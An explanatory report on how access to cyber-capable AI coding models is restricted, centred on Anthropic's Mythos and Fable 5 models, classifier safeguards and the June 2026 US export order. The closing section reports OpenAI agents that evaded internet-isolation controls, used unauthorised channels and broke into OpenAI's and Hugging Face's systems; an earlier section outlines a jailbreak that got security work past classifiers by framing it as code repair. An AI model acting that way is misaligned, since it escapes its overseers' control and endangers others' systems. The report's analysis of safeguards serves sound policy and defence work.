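# Restricting AI coding models over their ability to find software vulnerabilities

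## What cyber-capable coding models do, and how access to them can be restricted

Coding models are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that can read, write and run software. The better ones also find security flaws in the code they read, and since early 2026 the strongest have been able to turn those flaws into working attacks. Companies want this ability to protect their own systems, while criminals and hostile states want it to break into other people's. AI developers and governments have responded by restricting access, sometimes only to the dangerous capability and sometimes to the whole model. People disagree about which restriction is justified, and when.

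A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do something its owner does not want. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Attackers have exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, according to *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, a policy analysis from Just Security.

A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw. It protects only the machines it is installed on, and installation often lags weeks or months behind release. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, so no patch exists. An N-day is one that they know about but that many users have not yet patched. A skilled reader can work out the flaw from a published patch and attack anyone who has not installed it. That used to take weeks, but Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, could do it in hours, according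 to company research that Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported in June.

### The stages of security work

Security work on a body of code has five stages: searching the code, recognising a flaw, confirming it, repairing it, and building an exploit. Defenders need the first four, and attackers need all but the repair. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested the model on most of these stages in the weeks before it was announced.

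The researchers used a scaffold, the software around a model that chooses what the model looks at, gives it tools and checks its results. A big program contains far more code than anyone can study line by line, so the model first graded each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to hold an interesting bug. A file that only lists constants would get a 1, and a file that takes in raw data from the internet or handles logins would get a 5. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest grades. Most of the money in such a search is spent on runs that find nothing important. A thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody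 could have known beforehand which run would find it.

The model looks for flaws by reading the code and guessing where its behaviour departs from what the programmer intended. Fuzzers, the most common kind of older automated tool, instead feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that a great many services use to process video. The code failed only on a very peculiar video, and automated tools had hit the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

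Confirming suspected flaws matters because false alarms waste the time of maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after software. In Anthropic's set-up, the model ran the program to test each suspicion and revised its guess if necessary. It then produced either nothing or a report with a proof of concept, a demonstration that triggers the flaw. A fresh copy of the model filtered out trivial reports, and human contractors checked the most severe ones before anything went to a maintainer. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed.

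Repairing a vulnerability is ordinary programming in which someone changes the code to remove the flaw without breaking anything else. Models can draft patches, but a maintainer has to review, test and release them, which is slow. When Carlini and colleagues published their account, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

Building an exploit is harder than confirming a bug. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof of concept shows a bug is reachable, but not that an attacker could do any harm with it. An exploit has to turn the bug into some control over the machine despite modern software's defences, which may require combining several flaws. Mythos Preview was much better at this than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, the best model Anthropic sold at the time. Opus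 4.6 had turned flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it got 181 working exploits. The test left out some of the browser's protections, so the figure overstates what would work against a real user, but the comparison between the two models is still valid.

AI models' abilities to find software flaws and to exploit them have not advanced at the same pace. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them tests of exploit building, into one index and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The evidence for a leap in finding flaws was much weaker. Companies with access to the model reported far more vulnerabilities than before, but they were also spending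 far more on looking, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Epoch AI also notes that building exploits can help defenders, because a model that can exploit a suspected flaw can confirm that it is real, which reduces false alarms.

### Why programming skill carries over

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for any of this. Carlini and colleagues write that the abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is plausible because each stage of the work draws on those general abilities. A programmer who is debugging reads unfamiliar code, works out what it does, and compares that with what it should do. Someone looking for a vulnerability does the same, then asks whether an outsider could trigger the faulty behaviour on purpose. Confirming a flaw requires running the software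 and writing tests for it. Building an exploit requires writing a program under very unusual constraints and the autonomy to keep working through many failed attempts.

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a researcher's blog essay, questions this account and suggests that Anthropic probably did train the model seriously on cyber tasks with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. A later model allows a partial check, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that the company deliberately kept cyber tasks out of that model's training. Quartz (2026) reported that on Anthropic's own test, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. However, Opus 5 built working exploits for only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Skill at finding vulnerabilities therefore does seem to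 come with general ability. The evidence is less clear for exploits, since Mythos 5's lead could come from greater general strength or from training that Opus 5 never had.

These abilities are dual use, meaning they help both defenders and attackers of systems. Anthropic gives the example of scanning a codebase for vulnerabilities, which a company does to protect its product and an attacker does before breaking in. The two requests can look identical, differing only in who makes them and whether that person has permission to test the system.

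How much harm a model could do also depends on its uplift, meaning what it adds to what a person could already do with other available tools. Uplift changes over time even if the model stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find it at that moment, so a model that could would have given an attacker a large uplift. A model that finds it today adds nothing, because every scanner already detects it.

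### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to the partners of Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software before similarly capable models spread. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

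Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public applied to the whole general-purpose model, which was better than its predecessors at research and office work as well as at security. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, attributes the decision largely to the model's cybersecurity skills. According to Cheng and colleagues, its ability to build exploits was one of the main reasons. The *System Card* adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, did not require the decision, so it was a judgement about this particular case.

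Some observers doubted the motive. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the caution might be justified but had elements of a publicity stunt. It noted that OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of disinformation that later, stronger models did not bear out. The comparison has limits, because Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview independently and judged it a "step up" over other leading models, as Just Security reports.

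The restriction was not expected to hold for long. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, estimated that other companies would release comparable models within 6 to 18 months, and OpenAI was already preparing one for a small group of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Just Security also expects rival developers, particularly Chinese ones, to release comparable models, and reports that at least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. It adds that European governments objected to a private American company deciding who could defend themselves. In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

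### The levers of restriction

Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview's capabilities because of one dangerous one, which is a whole-model restriction. The main alternative is narrow gating, in which the developer blocks particular tasks or reserves them for approved users, and leaves the rest of the model open to everyone.

Narrow gating relies heavily on safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Classifiers can wrongly block or wrongly allow a request, so developers set them to block some requests that are probably harmless in order to let fewer harmful ones through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this group of blocked requests the safety margin. A wider margin catches more attacks but frustrates more programmers by blocking their legitimate requests.

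Users can sometimes get around these defences with certain ways of prompting the model, called jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, which may or may not be harmful. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours and is much more serious. Anthropic concedes that probably no model can be made fully immune to jailbreaks.

These restrictions work only if the model runs on computers its developer controls. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that make up the trained system) and run it on their own computers. The developer can no longer control who uses it, and users can run it without the classifier.

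| Lever | Who applies it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the whole model | The developer by choice, or a government by order | Comparable models from other developers; theft and leaks |
| Block particular tasks | The developer, with classifiers and by training the model to refuse | Jailbreaks; harmful requests that look harmless |
| Check users (verified access) | The developer, sometimes with government approval of the list | Misuse by an approved user or through a stolen account |
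| Limit by nationality or country | A government, with the developer enforcing the rule | Attackers of a permitted nationality; false identities |
| Remove the capability in training | The developer, before release | Skill that returns with general coding ability or with later training |

Developers combine these measures. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public and restricted models as of December 2026, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable, the public version, has safeguards that block or limit risky work. Vetted organisations can get fuller capability in Mythos through verified access, in which the developer checks who the users are and what they want the model for.

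Removal in training is the only method in the table that could stay with an open-weight model after its release, but it has a poor record so far. Unlearning tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, while filtering takes the dangerous material out of the training data beforehand. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) notes that further training can rapidly undo unlearning, whereas filtering resists better. Actively suppressing the unwanted knowledge during the main phase of training had a stronger effect in that study. A small model then needed over 20 times as much additional training material to regain an unfiltered model's performance on medical text as it did after filtering alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Jones and Anil, 2025) notes that labelling harmful text for filtering is expensive at scale, and that even a little mislabelled material may be enough for a large model to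 learn from.

These experiments concerned medicine, biology and a foreign language, and it is doubtful how far their results apply to finding vulnerabilities. Medical knowledge sits largely in medical texts, which a filter can find. If the ability to find vulnerabilities comes from being good at code in general, there is no comparable body of text to remove. ITPro quotes Anthropic as having "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7, which was released shortly after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, but it was also less capable overall, so the comparison cannot show how much those efforts contributed.

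A limit by nationality is hard to enforce because an online service seldom knows its users' nationalities. On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them, both inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

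## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order came three days after Anthropic released the two models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model and differ only in their safeguards and in who may use them. On 9 June Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners for defensive security work, and released Fable 5 to everyone. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into another model, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains.

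Anthropic expected this to annoy some customers. It said it had set the safety margin much wider than at any earlier launch and had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before release. Fortune (2026) reported early data showing that at least 95% of sessions never fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff, working with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms, had also spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

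A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that US officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for a new executive order on AI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. That order, dated 2 June, set up voluntary testing of the most advanced models before release. It explicitly avoided a licensing regime, as Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) points out, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed licensing on Anthropic alone.

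Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. It was fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models, and Project Glasswing had caused a separate quarrel. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said that it had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request, without naming the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and so before anyone had reported a way around its safeguards.

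### The Amazon report

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was among the first Glasswing partners. Its researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after launch, found a way past some of the safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call scheduled on another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers.

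At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

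Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, has given the best outside description of the report, which Anthropic shared with her privately. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but did closely related work when the researchers asked it to fix the code. The researchers used flaws that were already public and others that they had planted themselves. She told the Washington Examiner that they reported no new vulnerabilities in real software (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). Anthropic says that the model also wrote code in one case showing how to exploit a flaw, and that less capable models could do the same work.

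Some accounts make the bypass sound much bigger. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Nothing in Moussouris' description supports that. She got the report from Anthropic and campaigned against the order, so she is not neutral, but she appears to have been the only outside expert who had read the report when she wrote. Anthropic's own account, written after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, matches hers. Anthropic classes the bypass as minor and says it reached into the safety margin, where the classifiers block work that is probably harmless.

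### The calls of 12 June

On Friday 12 June, officials and Anthropic's executives spoke by phone, and the two sides disagree about what happened. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public statement of the government's side in a post on X. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* quotes Sacks as presenting what he believed to be true after conversations with people inside and outside government, so his account is at least partly second-hand. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports further parts of the post. Most of the remaining details come from unnamed officials and unnamed people close to Anthropic.

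| Point in dispute | The officials' account | The account from Anthropic's side | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact that day | Officials spent hours from early Friday trying to get the model pulled | The government called at 1 p.m. Washington time | Axios |
| The request | Fix the bypass or withdraw the model | Take both models down within 90 minutes | Tom's Hardware; Axios |
| The explanation | Officials told Anthropic about the jailbreak | Officials mentioned a "national security threat" and gave no details | Albergotti; Axios |
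| The answer | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the bypass not serious and refused to fix it | The company never refused to fix anything | Albergotti; Fox Business |
| Reaching Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat and unavailable | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes | Fox Business |

In both accounts, officials wanted the model taken down, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and Fable 5 was still online when the order arrived. The accounts differ on whether officials gave Anthropic a real chance to repair the safeguards, and whether the company knew enough to do it.

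Anthropic's complaint about missing details is weaker than it looks, because Amazon had already told the company about the bypass, and by Friday evening Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. But the 90-minute deadline left very little time to train and test a new classifier, and Anthropic took about two weeks to produce the one it eventually used. It could meet the deadline only by switching the model off. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". Anthropic could have paused access but chose not to, because it thought that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

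### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. From then on, the company needed a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, wherever that person lived. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Under the government's "deemed export" standard, giving a foreigner inside the United States access to a controlled technology counts as exporting it. Lawyers dispute whether that standard can apply to a model that people only use remotely, but Anthropic complied.

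The order covered foreign nationals abroad and those living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could have blocked users abroad, because an online service can usually tell roughly where a connection comes from. But to keep serving Americans, it would have had to check every user's citizenship, which it could not do. Many people also use such models through other companies' products, so the developer does not deal with them directly. The order took effect immediately, which left no time to set up checks. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for all customers, while its other models stayed online.

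Compliance was not necessarily easier for Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had chosen the organisations that used it. The letter covered both the foreign organisations among them and any foreign employees of the American ones. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. That is possible, but the wording of the order and the threat of penalties are enough to explain the decision.

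Officials gave several reasons for the order. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that it prohibits access from within China. Sacks presented the matter as a jailbreak that needed fixing. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks.

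These concerns call for different restrictions. If the concern was a gap in Fable 5's safeguards, a better classifier could close it. A classifier on Fable 5 would not stop a foreign group that had got into Mythos 5, which would require tighter checks on users. If the government needed time to secure its own systems, it had a reason to delay the whole model, however good the safeguards were. Excluding people by nationality fits the fear of foreign intelligence services best, but not very well, because a foreign agency could use a stolen account or an American intermediary. The rule also shut out allied governments and companies that were using the models for defence.

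Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review, which he said the rules did not require. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

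### How the order ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can currently build. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

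The first concession, on 26 June, concerned Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed blocked. The new terms avoided the nationality problem because the government was now approving organisations, so nobody had to check the citizenship of individual employees.

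For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, and in the rest the model may give information too sparse to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, users get a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and promised to refine it.

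Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary, not a statement by CAISI. If it is accurate, CAISI, which Kessler had named as the place where the department assesses such models, thought highly even of the safeguards in place when Lutnick wrote his letter. The order could still make sense if the department mainly worried about who might get hold of the models, or if officials thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable.

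Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. He wrote that he did so after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Fox Business noted in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. The classifier was probably part of the reason, but Anthropic's promises to cooperate may have mattered as much.

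The new classifier lowered Fable 5's coding performance. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the returning model solved 54.8% of tasks in a software engineering benchmark on its first attempt, down about 10 percentage points from June. Opus 4.8 solved 45.3%, so Fable 5 had lost roughly half its lead over the weaker model. Its results on professional-services tasks hardly changed, as one would expect from a classifier that mostly catches requests about code. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can adjust its classifiers at any time, so the loss may not be permanent.

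In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. She argues that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they must use the weaker model whenever the classifier misfires. Before the controls were lifted, she predicted that any attempt to fix the bypass would only weaken the model for defenders. Mercor's figures support her prediction that the model would get weaker, although they measure general software work rather than security work in particular.

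### How far the case tests narrow restriction

Anthropic had already tried narrow gating with Fable 5 before the government stepped in. The bypass exploited the overlap between finding vulnerabilities and repairing code. A classifier that blocks the first and allows the second has to distinguish between requests that call for much the same work, and for a few days Fable 5's classifiers could not do so reliably. Anthropic was able to tighten them within about two weeks, but only by blocking more ordinary programming as well.

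The case is much weaker evidence about the most dangerous tasks, such as building a chain of exploits against a well-protected system. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic describes the Amazon researchers getting Fable 5 to do this, and nobody had reported a universal jailbreak by the end of June. The figure of over 99% also covers one known technique and does not show how well the classifier would block a new one. Even blocking the known technique may withhold very little, because refused requests go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same flaws.

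Anthropic withdrew the whole model instead of limiting access by nationality, so the order did not test that kind of limit either. The withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, and other capable models remained available. Neither Lutnick's public statement nor Anthropic's account includes an estimate of how many attacks were prevented in that time or how many flaws defenders failed to find. The arrangement of 26 June came closer to verified access, but the wider controls ended four days later, too soon to learn whether the approved organisations could keep such a model from people who would misuse it.

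## The case for holding back the whole model

In April 2026 Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to sell to the public. In June US officials turned much the same argument on Anthropic, which had by then released a successor to that model with safeguards around it. The argument has five steps:

1. The dangerous capability sits in the same model as the harmless ones.
2. Safeguards are a layer on top of the model, and they can fail.
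3. A failure exposes the capability to every user at once.
4. Nobody can undo the harm that attackers do before the developer repairs the safeguards.
5. The model should therefore wait until its developer has shown that the safeguards hold.

David Sacks made most of these points in his post on X, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in full in his newsletter, thezvi. Sacks wrote that "Fable is Mythos with guardrails" and that if the guardrails failed, Mythos' cyber abilities would reach "people who shouldn't have them". He held Anthropic responsible for patching any weakness in the guardrails, "big or small".

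### Safeguards that can fail

Anthropic agrees that the capabilities share one model and calls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "two configurations" of it. Its safeguards include both a layer on top of the model and training the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training doesn't remove the skill, so anyone whose prompts get past the refusals can still use it.

Anthropic had also admitted that good enough safeguards were hard to build. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, said that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need "highly robust safeguards", which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. Work on Fable's classifiers must have been well advanced by 2 June, and Anthropic may have decided that a very wide safety margin made up for their lack of precision. A sceptic could still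 reasonably ask what had changed in that week.

Britain's AI Security Institute supplied better evidence of weakness than Amazon did. According to Mowshowitz, who cites Fable's model card, the institute had demonstrated a substantial jailbreak and said it was making progress towards a universal one. Nobody had completed a universal jailbreak by the end of June, but an expert team's progress towards one is a good reason to wait.

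An administration official complained that Anthropic released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic had acknowledged that possibility at launch. It replied that every safeguard in the industry has this weakness, and that recalling models for narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Herrera and Nolan report that many security experts agree about the weakness.

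This reply refutes the strictest version of the argument, that any possible failure is enough to keep a model off the market. The government did not hold to that version, since it let Fable 5 return with safeguards that Anthropic says are probably impossible to make perfect. The reply does not refute the more moderate view that a model should be held back until failures are rare, expose little, and can be caught quickly.

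### How much a failure exposes

Sacks treated a gap in Fable's safeguards as if it exposed everything Mythos could do. A universal jailbreak would do that, but Amazon's bypass was far more limited. Anthropic gave the one exploit task in Amazon's report to eight other models, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

Sacks found it "difficult to fathom" how anyone could call such a jailbreak not serious when it made a cyberweapon usable. Mowshowitz answers that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would fail the same test, yet the government had not asked OpenAI to fix or withdraw it. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Politico reported that officials felt they had "proof" that Amazon's findings raised national security concerns. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that a US official said the government had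 also run its own tests, but the official gave no results. The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's account of the size of this bypass, although much of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

A supporter of the order could still argue that a small flaw in the safeguards suggests larger ones. Amazon's researchers found this one in only a few days and reported it, whereas a foreign intelligence service could search for months and would tell nobody. Anthropic responds with what it calls defence in depth, a combination of several imperfect protections. It aims to make universal jailbreaks very difficult to develop, leaving only narrow ones easy, and it watches for attacks so that it can shut them down. To do this, it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, a policy that it says has lost it goodwill with customers.

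Monitoring also weakens the claim that a failure exposes the capability to everyone at once. Someone has to discover the technique, others have to learn it, and the developer can close the accounts of people it catches. However, a jailbreak posted online could spread faster than the developer can respond. In June, Anthropic took about two weeks to replace the classifier, while the model was switched off. It has since promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

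### Harm that no one can undo

The most persuasive argument for holding back the whole model is that a mistaken release can't be fully undone. A developer can switch off a model in an evening, but attackers keep any exploits they have already built with it. In April, Mythos Preview could find flaws in every major operating system and browser, and maintainers had patched almost none of them. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, wrote that giving the model to "anyone with a credit card" would have handed attackers zero-day exploits for essentially all the world's software, and concluded that "it would be chaos." This is probably too strong, because building an exploit in a test is easier than using it against a well-defended organisation, but release would clearly have increased the risk.

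Copying is another harm that a developer cannot reverse. A rival can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a process called distillation. Albergotti reported that the White House feared China might do this with Mythos. Neither Anthropic nor the US government could then switch off the copy or add a classifier to it.

Anthropic accounted for this difference in its April plan. It said it would launch new safeguards first on a weaker Opus model, where a failure would do less damage, and use what it learned to protect models as strong as Mythos. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, called the extra time for defenders "a reasonable trade-off". Anthropic did not yet have adequate safeguards, so it could either withhold Mythos or release it largely unprotected.

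The officials' case in June was weaker on this point. Fable 5 already had strong safeguards, and the one published failure gave attackers nothing new. The suspected Chinese access involved Mythos, which Anthropic had never released to the public. Withholding a model lowers the risk of theft without removing it, as the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview had already shown. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example to patients if attackers break into their hospital through a flaw that a better model would have found.

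### Who has to show what

In June the government imposed on Anthropic the burden of proof that the company had placed on itself in April. When Dario Amodei read Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, he realised it would force the models offline and called Lutnick back. Lutnick replied that taking them offline was the goal, a US official told Axios.

The same official said Anthropic's engineers came to Washington wanting to prove they had already solved the problem. The National Security Agency and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, decided Anthropic's changes were not good enough, so the company made more. The heads of several agencies then approved the changes one after another until the models could return.

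This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be right if the safeguards were excellent by industry standards but still let through the technique that worried officials. The agencies' researchers may also have been more impressed by the safeguards than their superiors were.

The larger difficulty is that a developer can never prove that its safeguards hold. Testers can spend thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and one may still exist. Mowshowitz distinguishes between two demands that officials could have been making. He thought Anthropic could meet the first, to fix Amazon's particular jailbreak, within days, even if the fix was clumsy. It could not meet the second, to promise that nobody would ever find another. Sacks' post fits the first demand, but officials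 reportedly also wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. A person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the matter might come down to a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Without a stated threshold, a developer cannot know when it has done enough, and officials can keep asking for more.

Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency for warning that Mythos was dangerous, calling for regulation, and then playing down a jailbreak. Anthropic's tone was somewhat inconsistent, but when the order came, the company repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided they do so through a clear legal process "grounded in technical facts". Someone can support that and still think this jailbreak was minor.

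### What disappears along with the hacking skills

Withdrawing a model also stops people from using it for work that has nothing to do with security. On launch day, Fortune reported Anthropic's early figure that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to Opus 4.8. If that rate held, the classifiers blocked nothing in the great majority of the sessions that the order ended. The classifiers may have missed some harmful requests, but most people were presumably doing ordinary work.

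Mowshowitz argued that even a crude fix that cut the figure from 95% to 90% for a while would be far better than cutting it to zero. That depends on how dangerous the remaining holes are. A few weeks without a useful product would have been a minor loss if Amazon's bypass had opened up the full abilities of Mythos, but it was hard to justify for a bypass that gave attackers nothing new. The officials said they had not wanted that loss either, and one described export controls to Politico as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

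Anthropic's decision in April was less disruptive because the public had never had Mythos Preview and could keep using older models. It still kept a strong research and office tool from people who had no interest in hacking. According to the model's System Card, Anthropic's terms limited even the approved partners to cybersecurity work. As a result, nobody outside Anthropic could use the model's other abilities, and partners could use it only in the field where it was most dangerous.

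### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can still use a model that it withholds from customers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models when AI agents, copies of the models that work on their own with tools, got around controls meant to cut them off from the internet. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that OpenAI had kept for internal use.

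No customer had misused that model, and no outsider had jailbroken it. OpenAI was giving customers no access to it, so no customer rule could have restricted it further. The agents were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that such systems can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

Developers routinely test models without their full safeguards, because they need to know what a model can do before deciding how to protect it. Anthropic also tests "helpful only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards. The least protected version of a model is therefore often the one used inside the company. Developers can watch their own systems more closely than their customers' systems, but OpenAI's controls failed to contain its agents. In response, OpenAI is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access,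 tightening control over its models' parameters and spending more on monitoring their reasoning.

Before letting staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public. The System Card nevertheless describes a few problematic actions by early internal versions, and problems that Anthropic found in its safety processes after it started using the model. One day is a short review for a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell.

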